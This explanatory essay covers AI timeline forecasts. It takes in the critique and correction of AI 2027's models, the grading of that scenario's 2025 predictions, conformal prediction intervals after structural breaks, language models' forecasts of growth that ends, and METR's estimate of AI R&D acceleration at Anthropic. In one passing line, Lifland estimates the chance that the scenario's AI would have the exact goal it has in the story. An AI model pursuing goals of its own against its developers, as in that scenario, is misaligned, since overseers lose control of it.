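In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. A superhuman coder can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The project also published a timelines model to show why 2027 was plausible.

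The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to the length a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set that threshold at ten years, while a colleague set it at a month and a half. At the model's initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, this disagreement alone changes the predicted arrival date by more than two years.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal concentrates on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave 40% to 45% of the probability to a "superexponential" in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time T₀ and a reduction α, the horizon after time t is:

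H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α. With the model's central values, this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around the start of 2029. The starting horizon H₀ doesn't affect this date. When a Reddit user changed H₀ from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved only to 2035 and the most likely date was still 2026. The original model fixed α at 10% with no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential parameters.

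The model also fit the past poorly. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one forecaster's own estimate of the speedup was 3% to 30%. The second, preferred method was supposed to start from a curve fitted to the RE-Bench benchmark, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

titotal's critique then presents six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of them. They put a superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. In a separate comparison, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They fit almost equally well, yet one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

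### The reply, and a 27-month correction

The AI 2027 team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The poor fit to the past came largely from a bug. The model assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those factors, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. This fix, corrections from another critic and a few of the team's own together moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

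The outcome will be only weak evidence for one of these two forecasts over the other. If there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio in favour of the corrected version will be 0.70/0.45, or about 1.6. Critics found the error by reading the code, and the record alone might never have revealed it.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential fits past horizons well, though the team says this was partly luck because it had never checked the fit. The main defence of the curve is conceptual. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. The team also argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so later doublings should be easier. In the nanosecond test, an AI with a much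 shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve later.

These arguments make faster-than-exponential growth plausible at some point, but they don't establish that it starts within the range of task lengths that determines the forecast date. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and that the chosen curve is too aggressive for shorter tasks. He also agrees that the choice of function is fairly arbitrary. The team believes that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That may be true, but the resulting distribution is then best treated as a structured opinion. The project has since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

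### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced both methods with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the path from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the automated coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Time horizons determine how much effective compute this milestone requires, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

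The forecasts still depend heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in its own. It notes that changing one of the 33, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This factor, d, is the effort each doubling takes relative to the one before, so the old model's 10% reduction corresponds to d = 0.9. A value of 1 gives a plain exponential.

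It is hard to estimate d accurately from a short record. If the first doubling takes one unit of time and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) units. With d = 0.92, the project's central estimate, five doublings take 4.3 units, compared with 5 under exponential growth. That 15% difference would be easy to miss in noisy data. Fourteen doublings take 8.6 units, compared with 14 under exponential growth, a difference of almost 40%.

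The AI Futures Project has continued to revise its dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work with Lifland, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

### Grading the first year of AI 2027

The arrival dates in *AI 2027* can't be graded yet, but many of its predictions for 2025 can. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score the quantitative ones with a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The increase took six months instead of the predicted two, a pace of about one third.

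| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuations reach $500 billion in June | October |
| 80% time horizon follows the scenario's path | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
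| AI's speedup of software research | Well behind |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A note from July 2026 raises this to a preliminary 75%.

Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace multiplier gives adjusted dates. *AI 2027* had the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence run from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjust the 65% figure and get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

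A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters were too optimistic, because the scenario didn't represent their median forecast. The team says 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year. Timeline distributions usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the mode. In the invented example with a median of ten years, the most likely arrival time is about seven years, and the chance of arrival by then is 28%, so a calibrated forecaster who published that modal date should expect reality to be slower about 72% of the time.

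When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If each median is placed at the middle of the year, progress at a constant 59% of the story's pace would match Kokotajlo's forecast, and 37% would match Lifland's. On this rough calculation, a grade of 65% means progress was slower than in the story but slightly faster than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland did. The story's specific details are even less likely than its pace. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts the chance that the AI would have the exact goal it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

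### What the grades can support

The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the parts. Averaging over categories gives between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, where the scenario did well. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because most of their uncertainty about timelines is over what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce.

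That is also the best reason not to treat accurate input forecasts as evidence for the predicted date. Correct forecasts of computing power show that the modellers understand investment and chip production, but they reduce only the uncertainty about growth, which accounted for 15% of the variance in the invented example. Cotra forecast spending and prices correctly, yet her median now looks decades late. Results on capabilities are more informative, but AI could match the predictions for SWE-bench and time horizons and still need far more effective compute than expected to automate research.

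Modellers who grade their own predictions can favour themselves, and some of their choices change the score substantially. The time horizon scores 1.04 against a central path from the April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the path the project published in a graph, which contained a separate bug. Readers who relied on the graph would reasonably use the lower score.

Another choice put the graders at a disadvantage. The speedup of software research scored only 17%, and one of them explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their estimate of the starting level. They compared a new, lower estimate for early 2026 with the old, higher one for April 2025. This makes progress look slower than it was, although it correctly counts the original estimate as a mistake.

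There is little sign that Lifland and Kokotajlo inflated their grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, was more generous than they were and found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", with reality about a month behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its resolution, so others can recalculate the result.

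Their qualitative grades are harder to check. They rate as "fairly accurate" the prediction that coding agents would work like employees, although the story had people instructing agents through Slack or Teams and few people were doing so. They do count some misses. For example, the story predicted a lead of three to nine months between the top American companies, and they put the actual lead at zero to two months. An independent grader using criteria fixed in April 2025 might have graded the vaguer items differently.

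Even an independent grader could not have used the multiplier to measure calibration, because it compares one predicted path with one outcome and ignores stated probabilities. Measuring calibration would require the project to publish prediction intervals in advance. The multiplier is also slow to settle the main question, which is whether takeoff will begin in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even by the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about the answer.

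## Intervals built from past errors, and what a break does to them

A forecaster can use the errors in her earlier forecasts to set the width of her next interval. Farmer and Lafond's formula does this for technologies whose costs follow a random walk. Conformal prediction does it without a model of the series, and its intervals have guaranteed coverage provided that future errors resemble past ones. After a structural break they don't, and the forecaster has to rebuild her intervals from whatever errors she has collected since.

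### Half-widths from past errors

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. The forecaster fits her method on the early part of the data and then stops changing it. On later data, she records the absolute error of each forecast. Her 90% interval is her next forecast plus or minus a value that about 90% of these errors fall below.

Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, gives the exact rule. If the forecaster sorts m absolute errors from smallest to largest, the half-width is the error in position k:

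k = 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up

Suppose nine forecasts of benchmark scores had errors of −9, −6, −4, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8 percentage points, where a positive error means that the score was higher than the forecast. For a 90% interval, k is 9, so the half-width is the largest absolute error, 9 points. If the next forecast is 60%, the interval is 51% to 69%. With fewer than nine errors, k is greater than m, and no finite 90% interval has the guarantee. An 80% interval needs at least four errors.

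The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The next absolute error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and the quality of the forecasts, although a bad forecaster's intervals will be wide.

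The 90% is an average over all the sets of nine errors she might have collected. If hers are unusually small, her interval will be too narrow. If the errors are independent, one set in ten gives an interval with true coverage below 77%.

### A shift in the mean

Suppose AI progress speeds up, the forecaster keeps her old method, and every score is now eight points higher relative to her forecast than before. Her nine errors would have been −1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 16. Five are within the old half-width of 9 points, so an interval meant to cover 90% of outcomes would have covered 56%.

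Coverage falls quickly as the shift grows. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side. Coverage drops to 74% after the mean shifts by one standard deviation, 36% after a shift of two, and 9% after a shift of three.

A change in the growth rate can do more damage than a single jump. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and starts doubling every four. If a forecaster keeps extending the old trend, her forecasts will be 1.3 doublings too low after one year, 2.6 after two and 3.9 after three. Because the errors keep growing, she can't use the ones since the break to set a new interval width either.

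If she instead starts each forecast from the latest measured value, her one-year-ahead errors settle at about 1.3 doublings, even if she never corrects the growth rate. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry recommend corrections of this kind. They attribute most large, systematic failures in economic forecasting to shifts in a series' average level or growth rate. But any noise in the latest value carries over into the forecast, which makes forecasts worse when there has been no break.

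### Widening after a miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021 for series that may change at any time. It adjusts the intervals after every outcome. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, applies the adjustment directly to the half-width, q:

q ← q + γ(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target miss rate, and γ sets the step size. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1. If γ is 2 percentage points, each miss widens the half-width by 1.8 points and each hit narrows it by 0.2, so one miss and nine hits leave it unchanged.

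Adding up the updates over M forecasts gives:

miss rate − α = (final q − initial q) / (γM)

As long as the half-width q stays within a fixed range, the right side shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts M grows, for any series. Suppose a break requires q to rise from 9 points to 21. Each miss adds 1.8 points, so this takes at least seven misses. If q ends the period at 21, the miss rate is 22% over 50 forecasts and 11.2% over 500.

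A correct miss rate over a finished period doesn't make the next interval reliable. Cleo's 80% intervals, for example, had perfect coverage but were useless. ACI has a milder form of this problem because q keeps moving up and down. In one of Li's simulations, ACI's miss rate over 5,000 forecasts after a break was almost exactly 10%, but the true coverage of its next interval differed from 90% by an average of 7.8 percentage points.

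The kind of accuracy that matters depends on the user. An auditor checking last quarter's intervals wants the miss rate to have been 10%, but someone acting on tomorrow's interval needs that interval to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

### Two ways to restart

Some breaks have a date known in advance. On 1 October 2021, Australia's national electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. Li set a 90% interval for the daily price in New South Wales from errors before that date and kept its width fixed. The interval contained the price on 206 of the next 400 days, or 51.5%.

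A forecaster who knows the date of the break can make her next interval reliable by discarding all earlier errors and taking the 90% quantile of the n errors since. If those errors are independent, the expected distance between the interval's true coverage and 90% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many errors. Li proves that no method that uses the date can beat this rate in the worst case. This is because two error distributions can differ only near their 90% quantiles, and a small sample isn't enough to distinguish them.

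She instead restarts ACI to get the miss rate over the whole period close to 10%. At the break she sets q to the 90% quantile of all the errors so far, then temporarily uses a larger γ so that q reaches its new level sooner. If the errors have a fixed maximum, the gap between the miss rate and 10% normally shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as in the formula for ordinary ACI.

Li tested the methods on 1,000 simulated series in which the mean jumped by five standard deviations of the noise, and on others with no break. The table gives the average distance between the next interval's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, at the 50th forecast after the announced date.

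| Method | Large jump | No break |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of errors since the date | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Combination of several ACI step sizes | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary ACI | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Quantile of all errors, old and new | 89.4 | 1.0 |

Combining ACI step sizes worked best of five methods that did not use the date of the jump. After the jump, discarding the old errors brought coverage about a third closer to 90% than combining step sizes did. An interval that still used all the old errors almost never contained the outcome.

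The last column shows the effect of a false alarm. Nothing had changed, so restarting discarded good data and raised the average gap from 1.0 to 3.6 points. Restarting is clearly worthwhile after a jump of five standard deviations, but after a small jump it can do more harm than good.

### Nine real announcements

Li then examined nine real changes whose dates are recorded in official documents. Eight were rule changes in electricity markets in Texas, Australia and the eastern United States, and the ninth was the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision of March 2022. For each, Li checked how often an interval fixed before the change contained the outcomes after it.

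After four of the nine changes, coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%. After two others it rose to 98% and 99%, because the errors shrank. It fell to 77% after a reform of the Texas market in December 2025, to 66% after the Federal Reserve's decision, and to 51.5% in Australia. An announced change therefore often leaves the errors largely unchanged, and a forecaster who restarts at every announcement will often discard useful data.

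That happened with a longer series of 38 Federal Reserve decisions, used to test forecasts of the daily change in the ten-year Treasury yield. On the tenth day after a decision, the interval built only from new errors missed 90% coverage by an average of 12.8 percentage points, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 points for the five methods that did not use the dates.

Only the Australian change was large enough for restarted ACI to have a detectable advantage over ordinary ACI. Li inferred this from simulations of how the advantage grows with the size of a break and from a calculation of the smallest advantage detectable in each series. The result of one in nine therefore reflects both the small size of most of the breaks and the difficulty of detecting an advantage in a few hundred days of noisy data. After the Texas reform, for example, restarted ACI covered 88.9% of outcomes and ordinary ACI 89.7%,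 but a difference of less than 2.5 points was not reliably detectable in that series.

Even in Australia, restarting didn't make the next interval reliable. By the 50th forecast, a forecaster had 49 errors from after the change, but no method's interval covered more than about 45% of the remaining days. The first seven weeks were a poor guide to the following year, so prices must have changed again, and knowing the date of the first break doesn't protect a forecaster from a later one. The 400 days include Australia's energy crisis of 2022, which may have mattered more than the settlement rule.

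### Economic forecasts through an inflation surge

Oancea compared seven ways of setting 90% intervals when nobody announces the breaks. Of the 48 economic series in the test, 28 were inflation rates for the euro area and EU members, and the rest were American economic statistics, electricity demand and daily financial prices. For each series, Oancea trained a forecasting model once and kept it fixed, so only the intervals could adapt. The test period for the inflation series included the 2021–23 surge.

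| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series with coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 |
| Ordinary ACI | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 |
| Strongly adaptive method | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 |
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 |

The strongly adaptive method combines several adaptive rules that started at different times. It had the best interval score on 32 of the 48 series, compared with six for Oancea's method, and its intervals were about a fifth narrower. A user who needs the stated 90% coverage to hold might still prefer Oancea's wider intervals.

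Oancea's method gives more weight to past errors that are recent or come from similar economic conditions, and it also adjusts after every hit or miss, as ACI does. In Germany and Romania, its intervals widened as inflation rose sharply, while those of a competing method that adjusts only after misses widened later. Across the 48 series, the adjustment after each hit or miss did the most to keep coverage near 90%. Removing it raised the average distance from 90% coverage from 2.6 to 5.1 points, while removing the extra weight on recent errors raised it to 3.6 and removing any of the weights for similar conditions barely changed it.

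These results amount to far fewer than 48 independent tests, because the 28 inflation series all reflect the same surge. They are still good evidence that fixed intervals can fail badly when the economy changes, and that fairly simple adjustments can correct most of the problem within a series with monthly or daily outcomes.

The adjustments worked less well at longer horizons. For forecasts twelve periods ahead, coverage fell to 84.2% for Oancea's method and 78.6% for the strongly adaptive one, and split conformal had the best average rank on the interval score. A forecaster making twelve-month forecasts waits a year to find out that an interval missed, and the adjustment may then come too late. Yearly forecasts of AI progress have the same delay.

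Professional economic forecasters can also miss badly after they have seen a shock. The Federal Reserve publishes the typical size of past forecasting errors alongside its officials' projections, and estimates about a 70% chance that the outcome will fall within that distance of the projection. In December 2021, with inflation already above 5%, the median official projected 2.6% for 2022. Past errors implied a margin of about one percentage point on either side, but inflation was nearly 6%, so the miss was more than three times the margin. A single miss can't establish the coverage of these ranges, but it does show that errors from two decades of mostly low inflation were a limited guide to errors in 2022.

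### How much old data to keep

A forecaster who suspects a break must also decide how much older data to use, as with METR's fitting windows. Older data may bias her estimate of the new trend, but recent data alone may be too few to estimate it reliably. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that including some data from before the break can reduce the expected squared error of a forecast, even if the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened.

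A simple case shows why. Suppose a series has n quarterly changes since the break and the forecaster adds m changes from before it. The average change differs by δ between the two periods, and the changes vary around their average with standard deviation σ. If she averages all n + m changes to estimate the new growth rate:

expected squared error = (mδ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m)

The first term is the squared bias from the old data, and the second is the noise. With only the new data, the expected squared error is σ²/n, so adding the m older changes reduces the error only if δ² is less than σ²(1/n + 1/m). Old data are therefore most useful when the break is small and recent and the series is noisy.

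The time horizon is again an example, with an invented σ of half a doubling per quarter. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four, growth rises from 0.43 to 0.75 doublings per quarter. After four quarters at the new rate, a forecaster who uses only those four quarters has a typical error of 0.25 doublings per quarter. Adding the last two quarters before the break reduces this to 0.23, but adding the last eight instead raises it to 0.26.

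The improvement is small here, and it depends on knowing δ and the date of the break, which a forecaster usually has to estimate from the same few quarters. Pesaran and Timmermann also studied averaging the forecasts from several windows. For example, METR's three fitting windows gave time horizons of 19, 37 and 92 hours for late November 2026, which have a geometric average of 40 hours. Averaging avoids picking one window, but the interval still has to cover the separate trends, as with Todd's halfway forecasts.

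### Language models and growth that ends

Breaks can also change which forecasters do best. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 language models forecast series that grow faster and faster and may then crash. They measured each model's capability by its ECI score and its forecast accuracy by the CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution.

The cleanest test used 50 simulated epidemics. The language models were given 60 steps of rising case numbers, without labels, and produced five quantiles for dates up to 210 steps ahead. In every series, a public-health intervention later brought the epidemic down. More capable models made worse forecasts than less capable ones on these series, but better forecasts on series with linear growth and the same kind of crash. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which would be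 +1 if more capable models always did better and −1 if they always did worse.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| American house prices from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza seasons | +0.14 (could be chance) |

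The more capable models were better at detecting exponential growth, and they raised their 90% quantiles to follow it while their 10% quantiles hardly moved. When growth ended, the upper part of their distributions was far too high. Identifying a possible crash didn't always help. In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its median forecasts were still roughly seven million times the eventual level.

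Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because a break had already happened in each, so we can't use those results to estimate how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence of how common it is, since they cover every suitable season in the United States from 1928 to 1962. Influenza outbreaks grew less explosively and did not show the effect.

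The choice of score can affect whether more capable models appear to forecast better. In a simulated strategy game, capability had a correlation of +0.45 with performance on yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, but −0.42 with performance on matching questions about quantities under the CRPS at the longest horizon. A question about a single threshold doesn't distinguish a 90% quantile that is slightly too high from one that is a thousand times too high. The CRPS does, but in ordinary units it also penalises overshooting more than undershooting by the same factor. If the outcome is 100, a single-point forecast of 400 scores 300 and one of 25 scores 75, although both are wrong by a factor of four. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the models might be smaller.

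The experiment tested language models, so it doesn't show that more knowledgeable human experts would make the same mistake. Most of its breaks were also reversals, whereas the record score on an AI benchmark can't fall. One quantity in the strategy game, the number of technologies a player had discovered, couldn't fall either. More capable models forecast it slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. The result is therefore more relevant to AI companies' revenue, valuations and investment, which have grown quickly and could drop. When a language model gives an interval for one of these, the upper end needs particularly careful checking.

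### Too few errors since the last break

The evidence on intervals after a break comes from electricity prices, bond yields, economic statistics and simulations, all outside AI. It would apply to forecasts of AI progress only if the forecaster knew roughly when the last break happened and had enough forecast errors since then, and if those errors were close to independent and came from a stable process.

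Li's theorem gives an idea of how many errors are enough. If a forecaster sets a 90% interval from n independent errors since the break, the expected distance of its true coverage from 90% is at most:

√( 1 / (2(n + 2)) + 6.48 / (n + 1)² )

| Errors since the break | Largest expected gap | Time needed, quarterly outcomes | Time needed, yearly outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 2.5 years | 10 years |
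| 50 | 11 points | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| 400 | 4 points | 100 years | 400 years |

For 80% intervals, which are more common in forecasts of AI, the limit is nearly the same, at 29 points for ten errors. The average gaps in Li's simulations were about a third as large as these limits, at around 9.5 points after nine errors and 3.5 points after 49.

Even these smaller gaps are a problem for yearly data. Li calculated the exact gap for errors spread evenly over a range and found that it was more than ten points for any number of errors from two to nine. An infinitely wide interval has 100% coverage, exactly ten points from the stated 90%, so a forecaster with so few errors would come closer to the stated coverage, on average, by giving that interval instead.

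A forecaster who thinks the pace of AI progress last changed at the start of 2024 had eleven quarterly outcomes since then by October 2026. If everything else were ideal, the actual coverage of her intervals might typically differ from the stated coverage by about nine percentage points, and the theorem would guarantee only that the expected gap is below 29 points.

Her errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If she makes a one-year forecast every quarter, each forecast shares nine months with the next, so a surprise in one month affects up to four errors in a row. Adding more benchmarks would not help much, because their results are correlated. She also has to wait a year to score the first one-year forecast she makes after the break, so a benchmark may saturate before she has collected even ten errors.

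The process also has to stay stable, including the way she makes her forecasts. Conformal prediction assumes a fixed forecasting method, but people learn from their mistakes and change their approach. Todd's forecasts, for instance, changed after he stopped thinking about benchmark gains in percentage points. Such changes may well make later forecasts more accurate, but the earlier errors are then no longer a fair sample of later ones. Revisions to the measure also make earlier errors unrepresentative, as when METR replaced part of its task suite.

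Finally, changes in the pace of AI progress aren't announced in advance, so ACI may be restarted too early or too late. Li's simulations suggest that small timing errors do little harm. Moving the restart by up to seven forecasts in either direction changed coverage over the following 200 forecasts by about two percentage points. In quarterly data, however, seven forecasts span almost two years, and 200 span 50 years.

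ACI requires many outcomes, though it doesn't require a date. In the earlier example, where the half-width had to rise from 9 points to 21, the seven misses would take almost two years of quarterly forecasts or seven years of yearly ones. A larger γ would speed this up, but then every hit or miss would change the interval a lot.

Forecasters therefore have to set the width of an interval for AI progress largely by judgement, or from errors made in other fields. Farmer and Lafond could estimate how errors grow with the horizon because they pooled thousands of hindcasts from 53 technologies. A forecaster could start from their results and widen her intervals for the chance of another break, but she would have to judge how much AI progress resembles the falling cost of transistors or solar panels.

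## What happened to forecasts when AI progress changed pace

AI progress sped up in 2024, and it may have sped up again inside Anthropic from late 2025. In 2026 some companies deliberately slowed it. Few forecasts allowed for any of these changes, and people who watched only published results learned of the 2024 speed-up and the possible later one months after they began.

### The speed-up of 2024

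Epoch AI found the earlier speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet in April 2024 to the best ECI score over time. In data to December 2025, the score rose by about 15 points a year after that date, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later fit to data through September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted.

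A careful observer could have suspected the change by the end of 2024. Suppose a new best model appears every two months, scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores start rising 7 points a year faster than before. The third new model will then be about 3.5 points above the old trend. After six months, the increase estimated from all three models will be about 2.2 standard errors above zero, and a fourth model will raise this to 3.2 after eight months. This assumes that the observer knows the old trend exactly and tests only for a break in April. An observer who tested every possible date would often find a break of two standard errors by chance, so she would have had to wait longer, probably into 2025.

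Published evidence of the change appeared at about that time. The 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon suggested that its trend might have steepened in 2024. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox connects the change to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and notes that Epoch AI's chart supports this. Epoch AI's estimate of a 90% speed-up used data from the 20 months after the break.

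A forecast that extended the old rate from April 2024 onward would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025. A one-year forecast halfway between the two rates, like Todd's forecasts from early 2025, would have been 3.5 points too low.

### How long an interval lasts

Whether an error of 3.5 points matters depends on the width of the interval. Suppose a forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 14 points a year and always gives an interval of 4 points on either side of that trend. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the new trend pulls away from her forecast by 14 points a year and leaves the interval after:

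half-width / change in yearly growth = 4 / 14 = 0.29 years

That is about three and a half months. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, her interval had a 95% chance of containing the score before the change. That chance falls to 50% when the new trend reaches the interval's upper end, and to 7% after six months.

She would have had little time to notice the change. If a new best model appeared every two months, she would have seen only one before the interval failed. It would have been about 2.3 points above her forecast, little more than one standard deviation. A second model would have brought the evidence to 2.6 standard errors, but only after four months.

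She could instead have allowed for the change in advance. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that growth will double immediately. Her 80% interval for the rise over the next year then runs from about 12 points to 28, which is about three times as wide as the 11 to 17 she would give if she were sure that growth wouldn't double. In the four years out of five when it doesn't, she will look much too cautious.

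### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides evidence of a second speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, computing power and the use of AI in research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

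The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

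As with METR's own time-horizon trends, the confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR says the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

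METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimated speed-up is the recent growth rate divided by that earlier rate, so if the normal rate was 20% higher than METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the broader improvement. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

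The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence.

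One person's productivity can rise much more than a company's rate of progress, because research also needs computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of effective labour. Doubling every researcher's productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4, and a factor of 1.7 would require a 2.9-fold rise in productivity. A true 12-fold rise would speed up progress by a factor of 3.5, well above METR's estimate.

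Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He said the information was removed because it is commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its researchers also disagreed with each other about the evidence, so "about twice as fast" is best read as the judgement of a well-informed but divided team.

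### What was visible before November

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the score might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI or might have made an unusually large training run. As a test, he proposed checking whether the model's 80% time horizon was about six hours, which would mean six months of progress in two. METR measured just over three hours, which gave little support for a speed-up, although Mythos was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

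In its own risk assessments, Anthropic was also slow to consider that AI progress might speed up. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February case for low risk had overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up before AI could fully automate research. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This was Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. The estimate also concerned individual output, not the pace of progress.

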